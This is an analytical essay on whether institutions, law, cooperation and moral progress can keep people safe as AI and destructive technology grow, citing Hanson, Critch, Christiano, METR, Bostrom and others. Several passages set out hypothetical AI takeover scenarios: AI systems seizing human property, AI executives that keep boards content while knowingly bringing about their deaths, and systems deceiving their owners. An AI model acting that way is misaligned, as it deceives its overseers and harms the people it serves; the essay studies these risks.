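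The economist Robin Hanson thinks people worry too much about the values of future machines. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he asks readers to imagine having to move to another country. They would look for a place where they could prosper and where the law protected them from theft and violence. They would care much less how its citizens had answered a survey about values. Hanson argues that as long as robots are not vastly more capable than people, people should want them to be able and law-abiding, and that what robots want matters little if they get it mainly through trade.

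Once robots far surpass humans, people will be like retirees choosing where to live. They will have few skills to sell and will rely on their property rights. Hanson expects humanity to have a long and comfortable retirement as long as robots keep peace with people under the same law they use among themselves.

The blog post *Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains why powerful machines might obey such a law. It describes law as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. Anyone who wants to rob a minority must persuade most of that group to break the promise, and risks punishment for trying. Even those who could join the robbery may prefer not to, because its success would make another robbery more likely, and they might be the next victims. Neither reason depends on kindness, so both could apply to machines.

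*The case for AI property rights* argues that the other 49 states don't seize Alaska's wealth because doing so would hurt them too. That wealth totals about $1 trillion, not counting federal property. The other states could amend the Constitution to take it, and could easily win a civil war if Alaskans resisted. But according to the essay, seizing property makes everyone afraid of being next, so people stop working and investing, and even the winners find less to buy.

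A rough calculation shows how strong this fear would have to be. Suppose AI systems own 99% of the world's wealth and people own 1%. If the systems seized that 1% and divided it in proportion to what each already had, each would become about 1% richer. A system that cared only about its expected wealth would refuse to take part if it thought this would raise its own chance of later losing everything by more than about one percentage point.

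*Might law save us from uncaring AI* warns that a clear line between two groups makes it easier for one to rob the other without fearing that it will be next. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Georgia ignored the ruling, and in 1838 soldiers drove the Cherokee west. Thousands died on the journey, while white settlers' property remained secure. The line between humans and machines could be at least as clear. The blog post therefore recommends a wide variety of robots and human-robot mixtures, friendships and trade across the line, and a single set of laws for everyone.

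*AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law review article, argues that present law puts people and AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does best by permanently disabling or destroying the other, whatever the other does, even though a conflict would be very harmful. The article proposes letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can, so that both sides would gain from many small deals. These rights could give AI systems a reason to obey the law. But Grace argues that AI systems would find it hard to accumulate power if their earnings went to human owners, and letting them own property might remove that restraint.

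Carlsmith thinks Hanson takes too much for granted in expecting the law to protect people once AI systems hold most of the hard power. Carlsmith also doubts that training AI systems to fit into a human economy would give them values much like human ones. Grace notes that incentives keep many bad people from doing much harm, but expects that as agents become more capable, incentives will restrain only those with a smaller range of values. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* concedes that an agent stronger than everyone else combined could ignore the law, but argues that a large group of powerful agents could still keep one another law-abiding. In that case, people would be safe only if the powerful agents' law continued to cover people.

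### Institutions that need people

Legal protections may have extended to ordinary people partly because the powerful needed them. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. Sometimes these people refuse to cooperate. When hard-liners tried to seize power in the Soviet Union in August 1991, elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Being needed can help people even if nobody refuses. An employer who needs literate workers has a reason to support schools, whatever the employer thinks of them.

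This restraint has often been weak. China's government and the East India Company both depended on peasants but still took grain or revenue from them during famines. Needing people limits how long an institution can mistreat most of them, but it doesn't protect everyone.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove this restraint without any rebellion. In its account, economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they could not function without them. As AI replaces human labor and thought, people's votes and purchases will have less influence, and institutions will lose much of their reason to serve people. Losing influence in one area could also cause people to lose it in another. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to change the law in ways that further reduce workers' influence. The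 paper concludes that people might permanently lose control over their future, which would be a catastrophe.

This is a serious challenge to Hanson. Retirees do live well in many countries without working, but they vote, they have children who work, and most people hope to be retirees one day, whereas machines would not expect to become human. If institutions have treated people tolerably because they needed them, their record is also poor evidence of how institutions that don't need people would treat them. An automated army, for example, would have had no soldiers to refuse orders in 1991.

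But Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual process, and people would still have their votes and property when it began. They could use these to tax automated companies, or to keep people in positions where their refusal would matter. Whether they would act in time depends partly on competition, since a country or company that did so alone might fall behind.

### Trade between people and trade between machines

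The AI researchers Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano disagreed about how dangerous such competition would be. In a story by Critch, companies hand their management over to AI systems. At first, each board meets regularly with its automated chief executive to check that it is doing what the board wants. But the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to carry on without meetings. The system may warn that it will serve the board less well as a result. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement. The companies keep getting better at producing things and acquiring resources, until they leave people too few resources to survive.

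Christiano objected that the argument seemed to apply equally to people trading with one another, and asked why the outcome should differ if AI systems that faithfully served their owners took those people's place. Critch accepted the parallel, replying that people have not yet mostly lost sight of their basic goals but are on a slippery slope, and that many already feel their employers use them for purposes unconnected with their own values.

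Christiano also denied that the AI systems in the story were serving their owners, because a system that keeps its board happy from day to day while knowingly bringing about the board members' deaths is badly misaligned. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree, and warned against treating "nearly perfect" as "perfect". He pointed out that 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, while 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. The comparison holds only if small errors compound and nobody corrects them.

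They also disagreed about how quickly ruthless competitors would win. Christiano estimated that if savers on average put aside 99% of their income and one person saved only 95%, that person's share of the economy would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the fall is smaller, about 31%. The table shows how much the share would fall if that person saved less than 95% and everyone else still saved 99%.

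| Savings rate | Growth in own wealth | Share of the economy, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000 times | 100% |
| 95% | 6,900 times | 69% |
| 50% | 105 times | 1% |
| 25% | 10 times | 0.1% |

Christiano put the world's savings rate at the time at only about 25%. At that rate, people would become ten times as rich but lose 99.9% of their share of the economy. They could live very well on that wealth if their property were safe, but they might have too little influence to keep it safe. Christiano noted that taxes usually move much more wealth from high savers to low savers than this kind of competition moves the other way. This redistribution also depends on people keeping control of the governments that collect the taxes.

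A third participant thought that a few powerful governments would step in. They already regulate companies, and have invaded small countries, for reasons much less serious than human extinction. Their AI advisers, if honest, would warn them of the danger. Critch was less confident, and put the chance that competition between cultures would lead to human extinction this century at 10% or more, compared with about 3% for a world takeover by a single AI. Critch feared that companies devoted to efficiency would gain ground within one country, and that rival countries would then copy them to keep up.

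Their exchange suggests that trade becomes much more dangerous if the AI systems doing it deceive their owners. People who trade may compete hard, but they all need air and food, and most will object to a deal that would kill them. An AI system would object on people's behalf only if its values or instructions led it to.

### Time to notice and correct

Humanity survived decades of delay in regulating tobacco and leaded petrol because the harm was slow too, which left time to notice it and change the rules. AI systems could make decisions much faster than courts or parliaments can review them. In Critch's story, boards stop holding meetings because they take time.

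Organizations may still take a long time to adopt AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without escaping human control. They argue that people in many fields take decades to adopt new AI methods, largely for safety reasons. Grace adds that employers may prefer human workers if they cannot tell what an AI system values.

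Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. They predict that the pace of this transformation will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on AI's abilities. Even if AI greatly speeds up drug discovery, for example, clinical trials will still take years. They regard institutions as an important source of stability but think many need serious reform, and they want to find out whether trials could safely be made faster. They consider alignment only one of several defenses against AI risks and call society's resilience the most neglected of them.

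This gives some support to the view that institutions matter more than values. If hospitals and courts adopt AI slowly, they will have time to discover many of its faults. But slow adoption would do much less to protect people from a system that acted without an institution's permission, or from a company that dropped its safety checks to keep up with a rival. Reforms that bring the benefits of AI sooner could also leave less time to correct mistakes, unless they make those mistakes easier to detect.

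AI systems may be safe for now mainly because their capabilities are limited. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards and alignment training. They judged Anthropic's report far from adequate to rule out misalignment with confidence. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the company's internal report, so it is better evidence about the strength of Anthropic's case than about the models themselves.

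METR had access to much more of Anthropic's data for its second review, on AI systems that speed up AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again found that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. If the gap closes, the restraint that METR credits most will weaken, and people will have to rely more on the other restraints.

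## Whether destructive power has outgrown cooperation

Many people think restraints on power have been growing less effective for decades, because humanity's ability to destroy has grown much faster than its ability to cooperate. If they are right, civilization's past survival is a poor guide to its future even without AI.

### Two quantities with no common unit

Capability here means how much harm people could do, and coordination means how reliably they stop one another from doing it, through treaties, inspections or joint programs. Capability can be measured in units such as megatons of explosive yield or tons of carbon dioxide, but coordination has no unit. Counting treaties would give the ban on biological weapons, which nobody can enforce, the same weight as the agreement that is allowing the ozone layer to recover.

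Even a good index of cooperation could not show whether destructive power had grown faster than cooperation, because the index's growth rate would depend on where its designers set zero. Suppose the index rose from 20 to 60, a threefold increase. If the designers subtracted 15 points from every score, which would change no ranking, the same improvement would be a ninefold increase, from 5 to 45. The two quantities also overlap. The number of nuclear warheads measures what armies could destroy, but a fall in that number is also an achievement of diplomacy.

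One way to test whether destructive power has outgrown cooperation is to measure how much of each hazard remains outside effective control. Cooperation is falling behind if the uncontrolled part keeps growing after people have recognized the danger and tried to limit it, and catching up if that part shrinks. If destructive power were outgrowing cooperation in general, cooperation should be falling behind on most hazards, and newer hazards should take longer to control than older ones.

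### What people could destroy

The largest conventional bombs of the Second World War had an explosive yield of less than ten tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15,000 tons, and in 1961 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of about 50 million tons, which is still the largest ever detonated.

The table's warhead estimates come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), who have updated it for 2026. The yield figures come from declassified American data, and the emissions figures come from the Global Carbon Project.

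| Measure | Early figure | Peak | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads worldwide | A handful (1945) | 70,300 (1986) | 12,187 (early 2026) |
| Total yield of the US arsenal | Under 1 megaton (1945) | About 20,000 megatons (1960) | About 2,400 megatons (1994) |
| Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, per year | About 6 billion tons (1950) | About 38 billion tons (2025) | About 38 billion tons (2025) |

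Destructive power has fallen less than yield has. The radius of a blast grows only with the cube root of the yield, so a bomb with ten times the yield destroys an area about 4.6 times as large. Ten 100-kiloton warheads can therefore destroy more than twice the area that a single one-megaton bomb can. Missiles have also become much more accurate. Kristensen and colleagues warn against comparing today's warhead numbers with those of the 1950s, because today's forces are vastly more capable.

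AI computing power is growing much faster than carbon emissions ever have, and about as fast as the yield of the American arsenal grew between 1945 and 1960. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Carbon emissions have doubled about every 28 years on average since 1950. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also reports, in a finding dated October 2026, that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year.

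However, computing power is not destructive in itself, since the same chips can help someone design a virus or help a laboratory detect one. The comparison includes chips to show how quickly a general-purpose capability can grow, though nobody knows how much harm each chip could do.

### Agreements that worked

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the 20th century. In 1967 the World Health Organization began an intensive campaign to eradicate it, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The campaign cost about $300 million, and the United States and the Soviet Union both supported it during the Cold War. Smallpox was unusually easy to track because its rash was obvious. It also had no animal hosts, and one cheap vaccine dose gave years of protection. Polio is much harder to find, because fewer than 1% of infections cause paralysis. A campaign to eradicate it began in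 1988, and Afghanistan and Pakistan still had cases in 2025.

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals it covers, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Two chemists had warned about CFCs in 1974, and in 1985 British scientists reported that a hole in the ozone layer was opening over Antarctica every spring. Governments agreed on the protocol two years later, and every member of the United Nations has since joined. UN scientists expect the ozone layer to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

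A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could sell substitutes. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Scientists could also detect cheating. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell soon afterward.

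The number of nuclear warheads has fallen by 83% since 1986. American and Soviet leaders agreed in 1987 to eliminate a whole class of missiles and let each other's inspectors watch, and in 1991 they agreed to cut their long-range forces. Kristensen and colleagues point out that the overwhelming majority of the reduction happened in the 1990s, though officials often credit current or recent agreements. By the time of those cuts, the end of the Cold War had removed much of the reason for keeping so many weapons.

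### Agreements that failed or lapsed

Fossil-fuel emissions are now about two-thirds higher than in 1992, when countries signed the UN climate convention. In its *Emissions Gap Report 2025*, the UN Environment Programme calculated that total greenhouse-gas emissions in 2035 would have to be 35% below their 2019 level to keep warming to 2°C, and 55% below it for 1.5°C. Countries' promises under the Paris Agreement would cut emissions by only about 15%, even if every country kept them. The United States left the agreement in January 2026.

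Coordination on climate is losing by the test proposed above, since emissions are still rising more than three decades after governments recognized the danger. But it has done some good. The same report projected 2.8°C of warming this century under current policies, down from 3–3.5°C when countries adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015. Much of the improvement came from cheaper solar panels and batteries, which make cutting emissions less of a sacrifice.

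The Biological Weapons Convention has banned germ weapons since 1975 but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union, which had proposed the eradication of smallpox, signed the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the program, later wrote that it had produced tons of smallpox. Talks on inspections collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, and the treaty has had a permanent staff of about four people. The Chemical Weapons Convention does have inspectors, who in 2023 finished verifying the destruction of every stockpile its members had declared. Inspections did not prevent Syria from using chemical weapons, but they gave other countries a way to check what governments told them.

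New START, the last treaty restricting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads. The two countries stopped exchanging data under it in 2023. Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals* reports that the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. China, which the treaty never covered, now has about 620 warheads, and by January 2026 it had loaded hundreds of missiles into new silos. Nuclear advocates in the United States are pressing for a response.

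The total number of warheads is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired weapons. The number available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). That number grew by 141 over the year, while the total fell by 144, according to L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons*. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, thinks new warheads will probably soon outnumber those dismantled each year.

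There has been no headlong nuclear arms race so far. The United States is still slowly reducing its usable stockpile. Five years ago the Pentagon predicted a significant increase in Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, but *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) finds that this has not happened. About 9,745 usable warheads still remain worldwide, and around 2,100 of them are ready for use at short notice.

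### When countries have managed to cooperate

In the successful cases, people could see the harm, or at least whether others were cheating. Stopping it cost little compared with letting it continue, and only a few governments or companies had to change much. In the 1980s, two countries owned nearly all the world's nuclear weapons and could count each other's silos by satellite. Climate change lacks all three advantages. Its worst effects come decades after the emissions, almost everyone contributes, and stopping them was expensive until recently. Countries give up little by banning germ weapons, but the weapons are easy to hide, since a laboratory that makes them can look like one that makes vaccines.

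These are a few well-known cases, and they don't fit the pattern perfectly. The smallpox campaign had to reach remote villages in dozens of countries, although it required little of each. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, yet cooperation to limit them is weakening, partly because China's growth means that three countries must now agree instead of two. The conditions can also improve. Cheaper solar power has lowered the cost of climate agreements, and better instruments have made secret CFC production easier to detect.

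The record doesn't show cooperation steadily gaining on destructive power or steadily falling behind it. Countries have eradicated smallpox and scrapped most of the world's nuclear weapons, but the arms agreements of the 1980s and 1990s did not lead to stronger ones. Newer hazards have not consistently taken longer to control either. Governments agreed to protect the ozone layer two years after scientists reported the hole, while the ban on biological weapons still has no inspectors after half a century. Even two years can be a long time, though, because at the current rate of growth, the computing capacity that AI companies add each quarter would rise more than sixfold in that time.

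### Whether war has declined

War has the longest data series of any failure of cooperation. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that violence of nearly every kind has declined over the centuries, partly because of stronger states, trade and wider sympathy. The most relevant part of his argument here concerns the period since 1945, which historians call the long peace. Annual battle deaths fell by more than 90% between the late 1940s and the book's publication, according to the news digest *Resources*.

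Much of the case depends on measuring deaths as a share of the world's population. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, analyzed 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years and criticized this method for inflating ancient wars. Historians' middle estimate for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China is 13 million deaths, compared with 73 million for the Second World War. Scaled to the world population of 2015, the rebellion's toll rises to about 390 million and the war's to 230 million. Estimates for the rebellion range from 8 million to 36 million, and Cirillo and Taleb think the true number could be only a tenth of the middle estimate.

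Which measure is better depends on the question. A person choosing a century to live in would want to know the chance of dying in a war, which depends on population. Someone who wants to know whether states have become better at avoiding wars has less reason to divide by population. Clauset (2019) remarks in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* that the number of people in Canada should not change how violent a war in Yemen is.

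Even with the rescaled figures, Cirillo and Taleb could not establish a decline statistically. Deaths in war have an extremely heavy tail, so a few enormous wars account for much of the total, and decades can pass between them. The average from the historical record will usually be too low, because the record is unlikely to include the worst wars that could have happened. They estimate that the true average is at least 1.5 times the observed one. Their result holds even with large errors in the data, including the loss of a third of the conflicts.

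Clauset tested a model in which wars between states begin at random, at a constant average rate, and their sizes always come from the same heavy-tailed distribution. Above about 7,000 battle deaths, the chance that a war exceeds *x* deaths is roughly proportional to *x*^(−0.53), so a war ten times as large is only about 3.4 times as rare. If Americans' heights followed a distribution of this kind, with the same average as now, Clauset writes, about 180 million people would be 17 centimeters tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone walking along a line of these people would pass long runs of tiny ones and might conclude that people were getting shorter.

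The data cover 95 wars between 1823 and 2003. Clauset counts a war as large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths.

| Period | Large wars | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 only | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

Chance could explain why the last period looks much more peaceful. When Clauset simulated histories in which the underlying risk of large wars stayed constant, 62% of them contained a stretch at least as long with as few large wars or fewer.

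This percentage depends on looking for a peaceful stretch anywhere in the record. With 24 large wars in 181 years, an average stretch of 64 years would contain about 8.5. If large wars occur at random, a stretch chosen in advance has only about a 15% chance of containing five or fewer. Someone who regards the arrival of nuclear weapons as an obvious turning point could argue for the 15% figure, but it is still too high to rule out luck.

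Clauset also calculated how long the peace would have to last to be convincing evidence of a change. If large wars kept occurring at the postwar rate, it would take about another 100 years from 2003. In an interview for Nautilus, *Here's Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, he gave a range of 100 to 140 years. Even if no large wars occurred, the wait would be only a few decades shorter.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller was similarly skeptical in *Only the Dead* (2019). He found that states used force against one another less often after the Cold War, but saw no sign that the wars they did start had become less likely to grow into enormous ones. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) found in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* that civil wars tend to become less intense once they are very large, but wars between states can keep escalating.

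With only 95 wars, a real but moderate improvement could easily escape notice, so failing to detect a change does not show that there was none. Clauset claims only that any change cannot have been dramatic. Other statisticians have looked for the most likely date of a change. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) puts it at 1950, though with considerable uncertainty, since 1939 and 1965 are also likely. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) lists other dates that researchers have proposed, including the 1830s, 1910 and 1994. Researchers would probably agree more closely on the date if the peace had an obvious beginning.

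Recent data make the optimistic view harder to hold. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) reports that 65 conflicts in 2025 involved at least one state, the most since its records began in 1946. Eight were between states, up from two in 2023. One of the eight was between India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons. Semafor's *Conflicts at highest level since WWII* (2026) reports that organized violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, up from 187,000 in 2024. At least 94,700 of them died in the war between Russia and Ukraine, and many of the rest died in attacks on civilians, above all in Sudan.

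These numbers are terrible, but they come to about three deaths per 100,000 people. During the Second World War the yearly rate was more than 500, though that estimate includes more kinds of deaths. Two or three bad years cannot settle the dispute, for the same reason that several good decades could not.

Clauset's model implies a 43% chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War in any 100-year period. If the model is right, the chance of a large war has not changed since 1823, and cooperation between states has neither improved nor worsened. But nearly all the wars in the data were fought without nuclear weapons. If states are as likely to fight as before but can now do more damage, the danger has increased without any decline in cooperation. Nuclear deterrence might instead have made the largest wars rarer, although the near misses of the Cold War suggest that luck helped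 too.

### Technology that may be ruinous by default

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed in their effects). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People have not invented such a technology yet, but if they did, they could not uninvent it.

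Bostrom's main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. In reality, building a bomb takes plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only governments have managed to produce, but nobody knew in advance that it would be this hard. If physics had allowed people to make a similar explosion at home from glass, metal and a battery, deterrence between governments would have been no defense. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be about 8,000 people today.

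Other black balls would not require murderous individuals. A weapon might give a decisive advantage to whichever country struck first, so that even peaceful governments felt compelled to use it. Or the climate might have been so sensitive that ordinary driving and heating would cause a disaster. People could also cause a disaster by mistake. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had misunderstood how one of the bomb's ingredients would react.

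Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless humanity leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments cannot reliably stop small groups from committing crimes, no global authority can solve problems between states, and people's motives vary so widely that someone will be willing to do almost anything. Devastation means killing at least 15% of the world's population, or cutting world output by more than half for more than ten years. Most such disasters would be recoverable in the sense used here. By Cirillo and Taleb's figures, humanity has already survived one, since the wars of China's Three Kingdoms period killed about 19% of the people then alive, though over almost a century.

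If the hypothesis is true, the survival argument fails in an important way. Civilization would have survived earlier technologies because of facts about physics and biology that nobody chose, and it could still collapse at the next one. But Bostrom considers the hypothesis plausible without claiming to have proved it, and it is hard to test because it concerns inventions that do not yet exist. It also describes only the default outcome. How destructive a new technology is depends partly on what people have already invented. A lethal engineered virus would be much less dangerous in a world with rapid vaccines and clean indoor air.

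Bostrom acknowledges that the remedies he considers could be dangerous too. Preventing every individual from using a weapon that is easy to make might require constant surveillance of everyone, and preventing states from racing might require something close to a world government. Either could fall into the hands of a tyrant whom nobody could remove, which would itself be an irrecoverable catastrophe.

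### Growing rich enough to be careful

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) offers a more hopeful theory. It models a world in which new technology makes people richer but also more dangerous, and finds that the risk of an existential catastrophe may rise at first and then fall, because richer people are willing to give up more for safety. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve and have used it to describe pollution, which often rises as a country industrializes and falls once its people can afford to reduce it.

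In the model, *A* is the level of technology, which also sets the most that people could consume. A planner chooses what share of this, *x*, they actually consume, and gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning risky products or paying for pandemic detection. The chance of catastrophe per year is

*k* × *A*^α × *x*^β,

where *k* is a constant. A larger α means that technology adds more danger, and a larger β means that safety measures work better. In the main example, α = 1 and β = 2. Suppose that technology doubles in a society that has so far spent nothing on safety.

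| Choice after technology doubles | Share consumed, *x* | Consumption | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consume everything | 1 | 2 times as high | 2 times as high |
| Keep risk the same | 0.71 | 1.41 times as high | Unchanged |
| Keep consumption the same | 0.5 | Unchanged | Half as high |

Poor societies choose the first row because they badly need the extra consumption. Richer ones choose something closer to the last row because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. A number called γ determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With γ = 1.5, a year of life is worth 1 at consumption level 4, 1.5 at level 16 and 1.75 at level 64, and its value never reaches 2, however high consumption rises. Each fourfold increase adds half as much value as the one before, but it still increases the total that extinction would destroy.

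Trammell and Aschenbrenner set the present existential risk in their example at 0.1% per year, a figure from an influential report on climate economics. Risk rises until about 2050 and then falls, and civilization has about a 65% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. In the long run, technology allows consumption to grow by 2% a year, but people choose to let it grow by only 0.8%, and risk falls by about 0.4% a year. The share of potential consumption they actually consume shrinks by about 70% per century. In the model, people therefore keep getting richer but must give up an enormous amount of potential consumption to stay safe. By one estimate that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite, the world spent only about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, though they think this greatly understates relevant spending.

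Faster growth makes this society safer by getting it through the dangerous period sooner. In the example, jumping ahead by ten years raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. If technology stopped today, the weapons that already exist would remain, so catastrophe would eventually become certain. A constant risk of 0.1% a year leaves a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years and less than a 1% chance of surviving 5,000.

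All of this holds only if safety measures are effective enough that people can reduce risk without becoming poorer, which requires β > α. Extra consumption must also lose its value quickly enough. If γ is 1 or less, catastrophe is certain in the long run, even if the planner makes the best possible choices. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite economic evidence that γ is above 1, but that evidence comes from ordinary financial decisions, and nobody has observed how much a society would give up to avoid extinction.

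The danger must also come mainly from having a technology and not from inventing it. If each new technology is instead a draw from Bostrom's urn, hurrying may bring no benefit. Suppose that 20 inventions each carry a 1% chance of catastrophe. The chance of surviving all 20 is 82%, whether they take 20 years or 200, and people can raise it only by making the inventions safer or by ceasing to invent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that faster growth has an ambiguous effect in this case, because it could also encourage people to spend more on safety. The 2025 version of their paper maintains that the safest rate of growth is usually above zero and may well be high.

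The model assumes that one planner makes the best decisions for everyone, and this assumption fits the nuclear record least well. The United States and Russia own 86% of the world's nuclear warheads, and neither keeps them because it is too poor to disarm. The world is much richer than it was in the 1990s, yet the number of usable warheads is rising again. This increase does not refute the model, because risk in the model's example also rises until about 2050. But it rises there because people still want the extra consumption, which warheads do not provide.

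In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an earlier version of the model, Carl Shulman argued that countries that fear being conquered may build dangerous weapons however much they consume. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reduce or even reverse their result, and say further research on what distorts the regulation of risky technology would be valuable. Rivalry between states is an obvious candidate for such a distortion, because each of the nine nuclear-armed states has to consider what the others might do if it disarmed first, a concern that a single planner would not have.

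## Whether understanding of values has kept pace with power

The planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model knows what is worth protecting and only has to decide how much to give up for it. Real societies have often been wrong about what, or whom, to protect. If a society's values are badly mistaken, its institutions can serve them faithfully and still do terrible harm. More power would then make the harm worse even if no proxy went wrong.

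### Knowing, accepting and acting

People who say that humanity has made moral progress may mean that someone understands better what is valuable, that more people accept it, or that institutions have begun to act on it. Evan Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, gives an example in which the necessary knowledge exists but is not acted on. Suppose a philosopher knows that people ought to protect conscious beings, a scientist knows that dolphins are conscious, and an engineer knows how to make nets that do not harm dolphins. Dolphins don't benefit until the three combine what they know and persuade the people who fish, or a legislature that can regulate fishing.

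Institutions can also change before beliefs do. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, describes how the Mormon Church gave up polygamy. In 1890, under intense pressure from the US government, the church's president announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

Laws and surveys give some evidence about what institutions do and what people accept, but it is much harder to measure whether people have come to understand better what is valuable. The obvious method is to compare past values with present ones. People in any period could use it to conclude that history had been leading up to them, because past values always changed into the ones they held. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote Douglas Hofstadter's description of friends on a beach at sunset, each of whom sees the line of light on the water pointing straight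 at them.

The same history can look worse by other standards. Under one form of utilitarianism, a larger population of happy people is better than a smaller one, so the fall in family sizes since the 19th century may have been an enormous loss. Many religious people would see the spread of atheism as a disaster. Growing agreement on liberal values also doesn't prove that people have discovered something about morality. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the agreement may reflect which countries industrialized first and won the major wars, or that modern economies may reward liberal societies. Countries that want trade and peace also have reasons to conform.

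Some moral errors can be detected without first assuming which moral view is correct, because they depend on false factual claims. Defenders of slavery often claimed that Africans were naturally unfit for freedom, and evidence can refute that whatever one's moral theory. But facts alone are not enough to decide between two well-informed, consistent views about what matters.

### The abolition of slavery

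The abolition of slavery is the strongest case for moral progress. For most of recorded history, large societies commonly allowed slavery, and few people proposed to end it everywhere. In 1787 twelve men formed a committee in London to campaign against the slave trade. Britain banned the trade 20 years later, and in 1833 it passed a law to free the enslaved people in most of its colonies. The United States abolished slavery in 1865, Brazil in 1888, and Mauritania, the last country to do so, in 1981. The International Labour Organization estimated that forced labor still affected about 28 million people in 2021, but no country now defends owning people as a legal right.

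Historians disagree about why this happened. Moral argument clearly mobilized the British public. In 1792 alone, Parliament received more than 500 petitions against the trade, many from towns that had nothing to gain from ending it. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that economics mattered more, because Britain's sugar colonies were losing their importance. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that those colonies were still thriving when Britain banned the trade.

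Enslaved people also fought for their own freedom. In 1791 they rose against their owners in Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony, which became independent as Haiti in 1804. A revolt in Jamaica at the end of 1831 helped persuade Parliament that slavery could not last much longer. In the United States, abolition took a civil war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers.

None of these explanations is enough alone. Argument seems to have mattered most in Britain, and force in Haiti and the United States. If force was a major cause, abolition is weaker evidence that societies correct their mistakes by thinking about them. Abolition also shows how long knowledge can go unused. Enslaved people could tell that something was wrong without philosophy, and Aristotle reported that some people in his time considered slavery contrary to nature, but more than 2,000 years passed before governments acted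 on that view.

Technology made slavery worse in the meantime. The cotton gin, invented in 1793, made cotton far more profitable, and the enslaved population of the United States grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860.

### Factory farming

People have long killed animals for food, but MacAskill and Moorhouse note that factory farming did not exist in 1900. By 2025, they write, factory farms were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year. They estimate that people slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, which comes to 73 billion a year, or about nine for every person alive.

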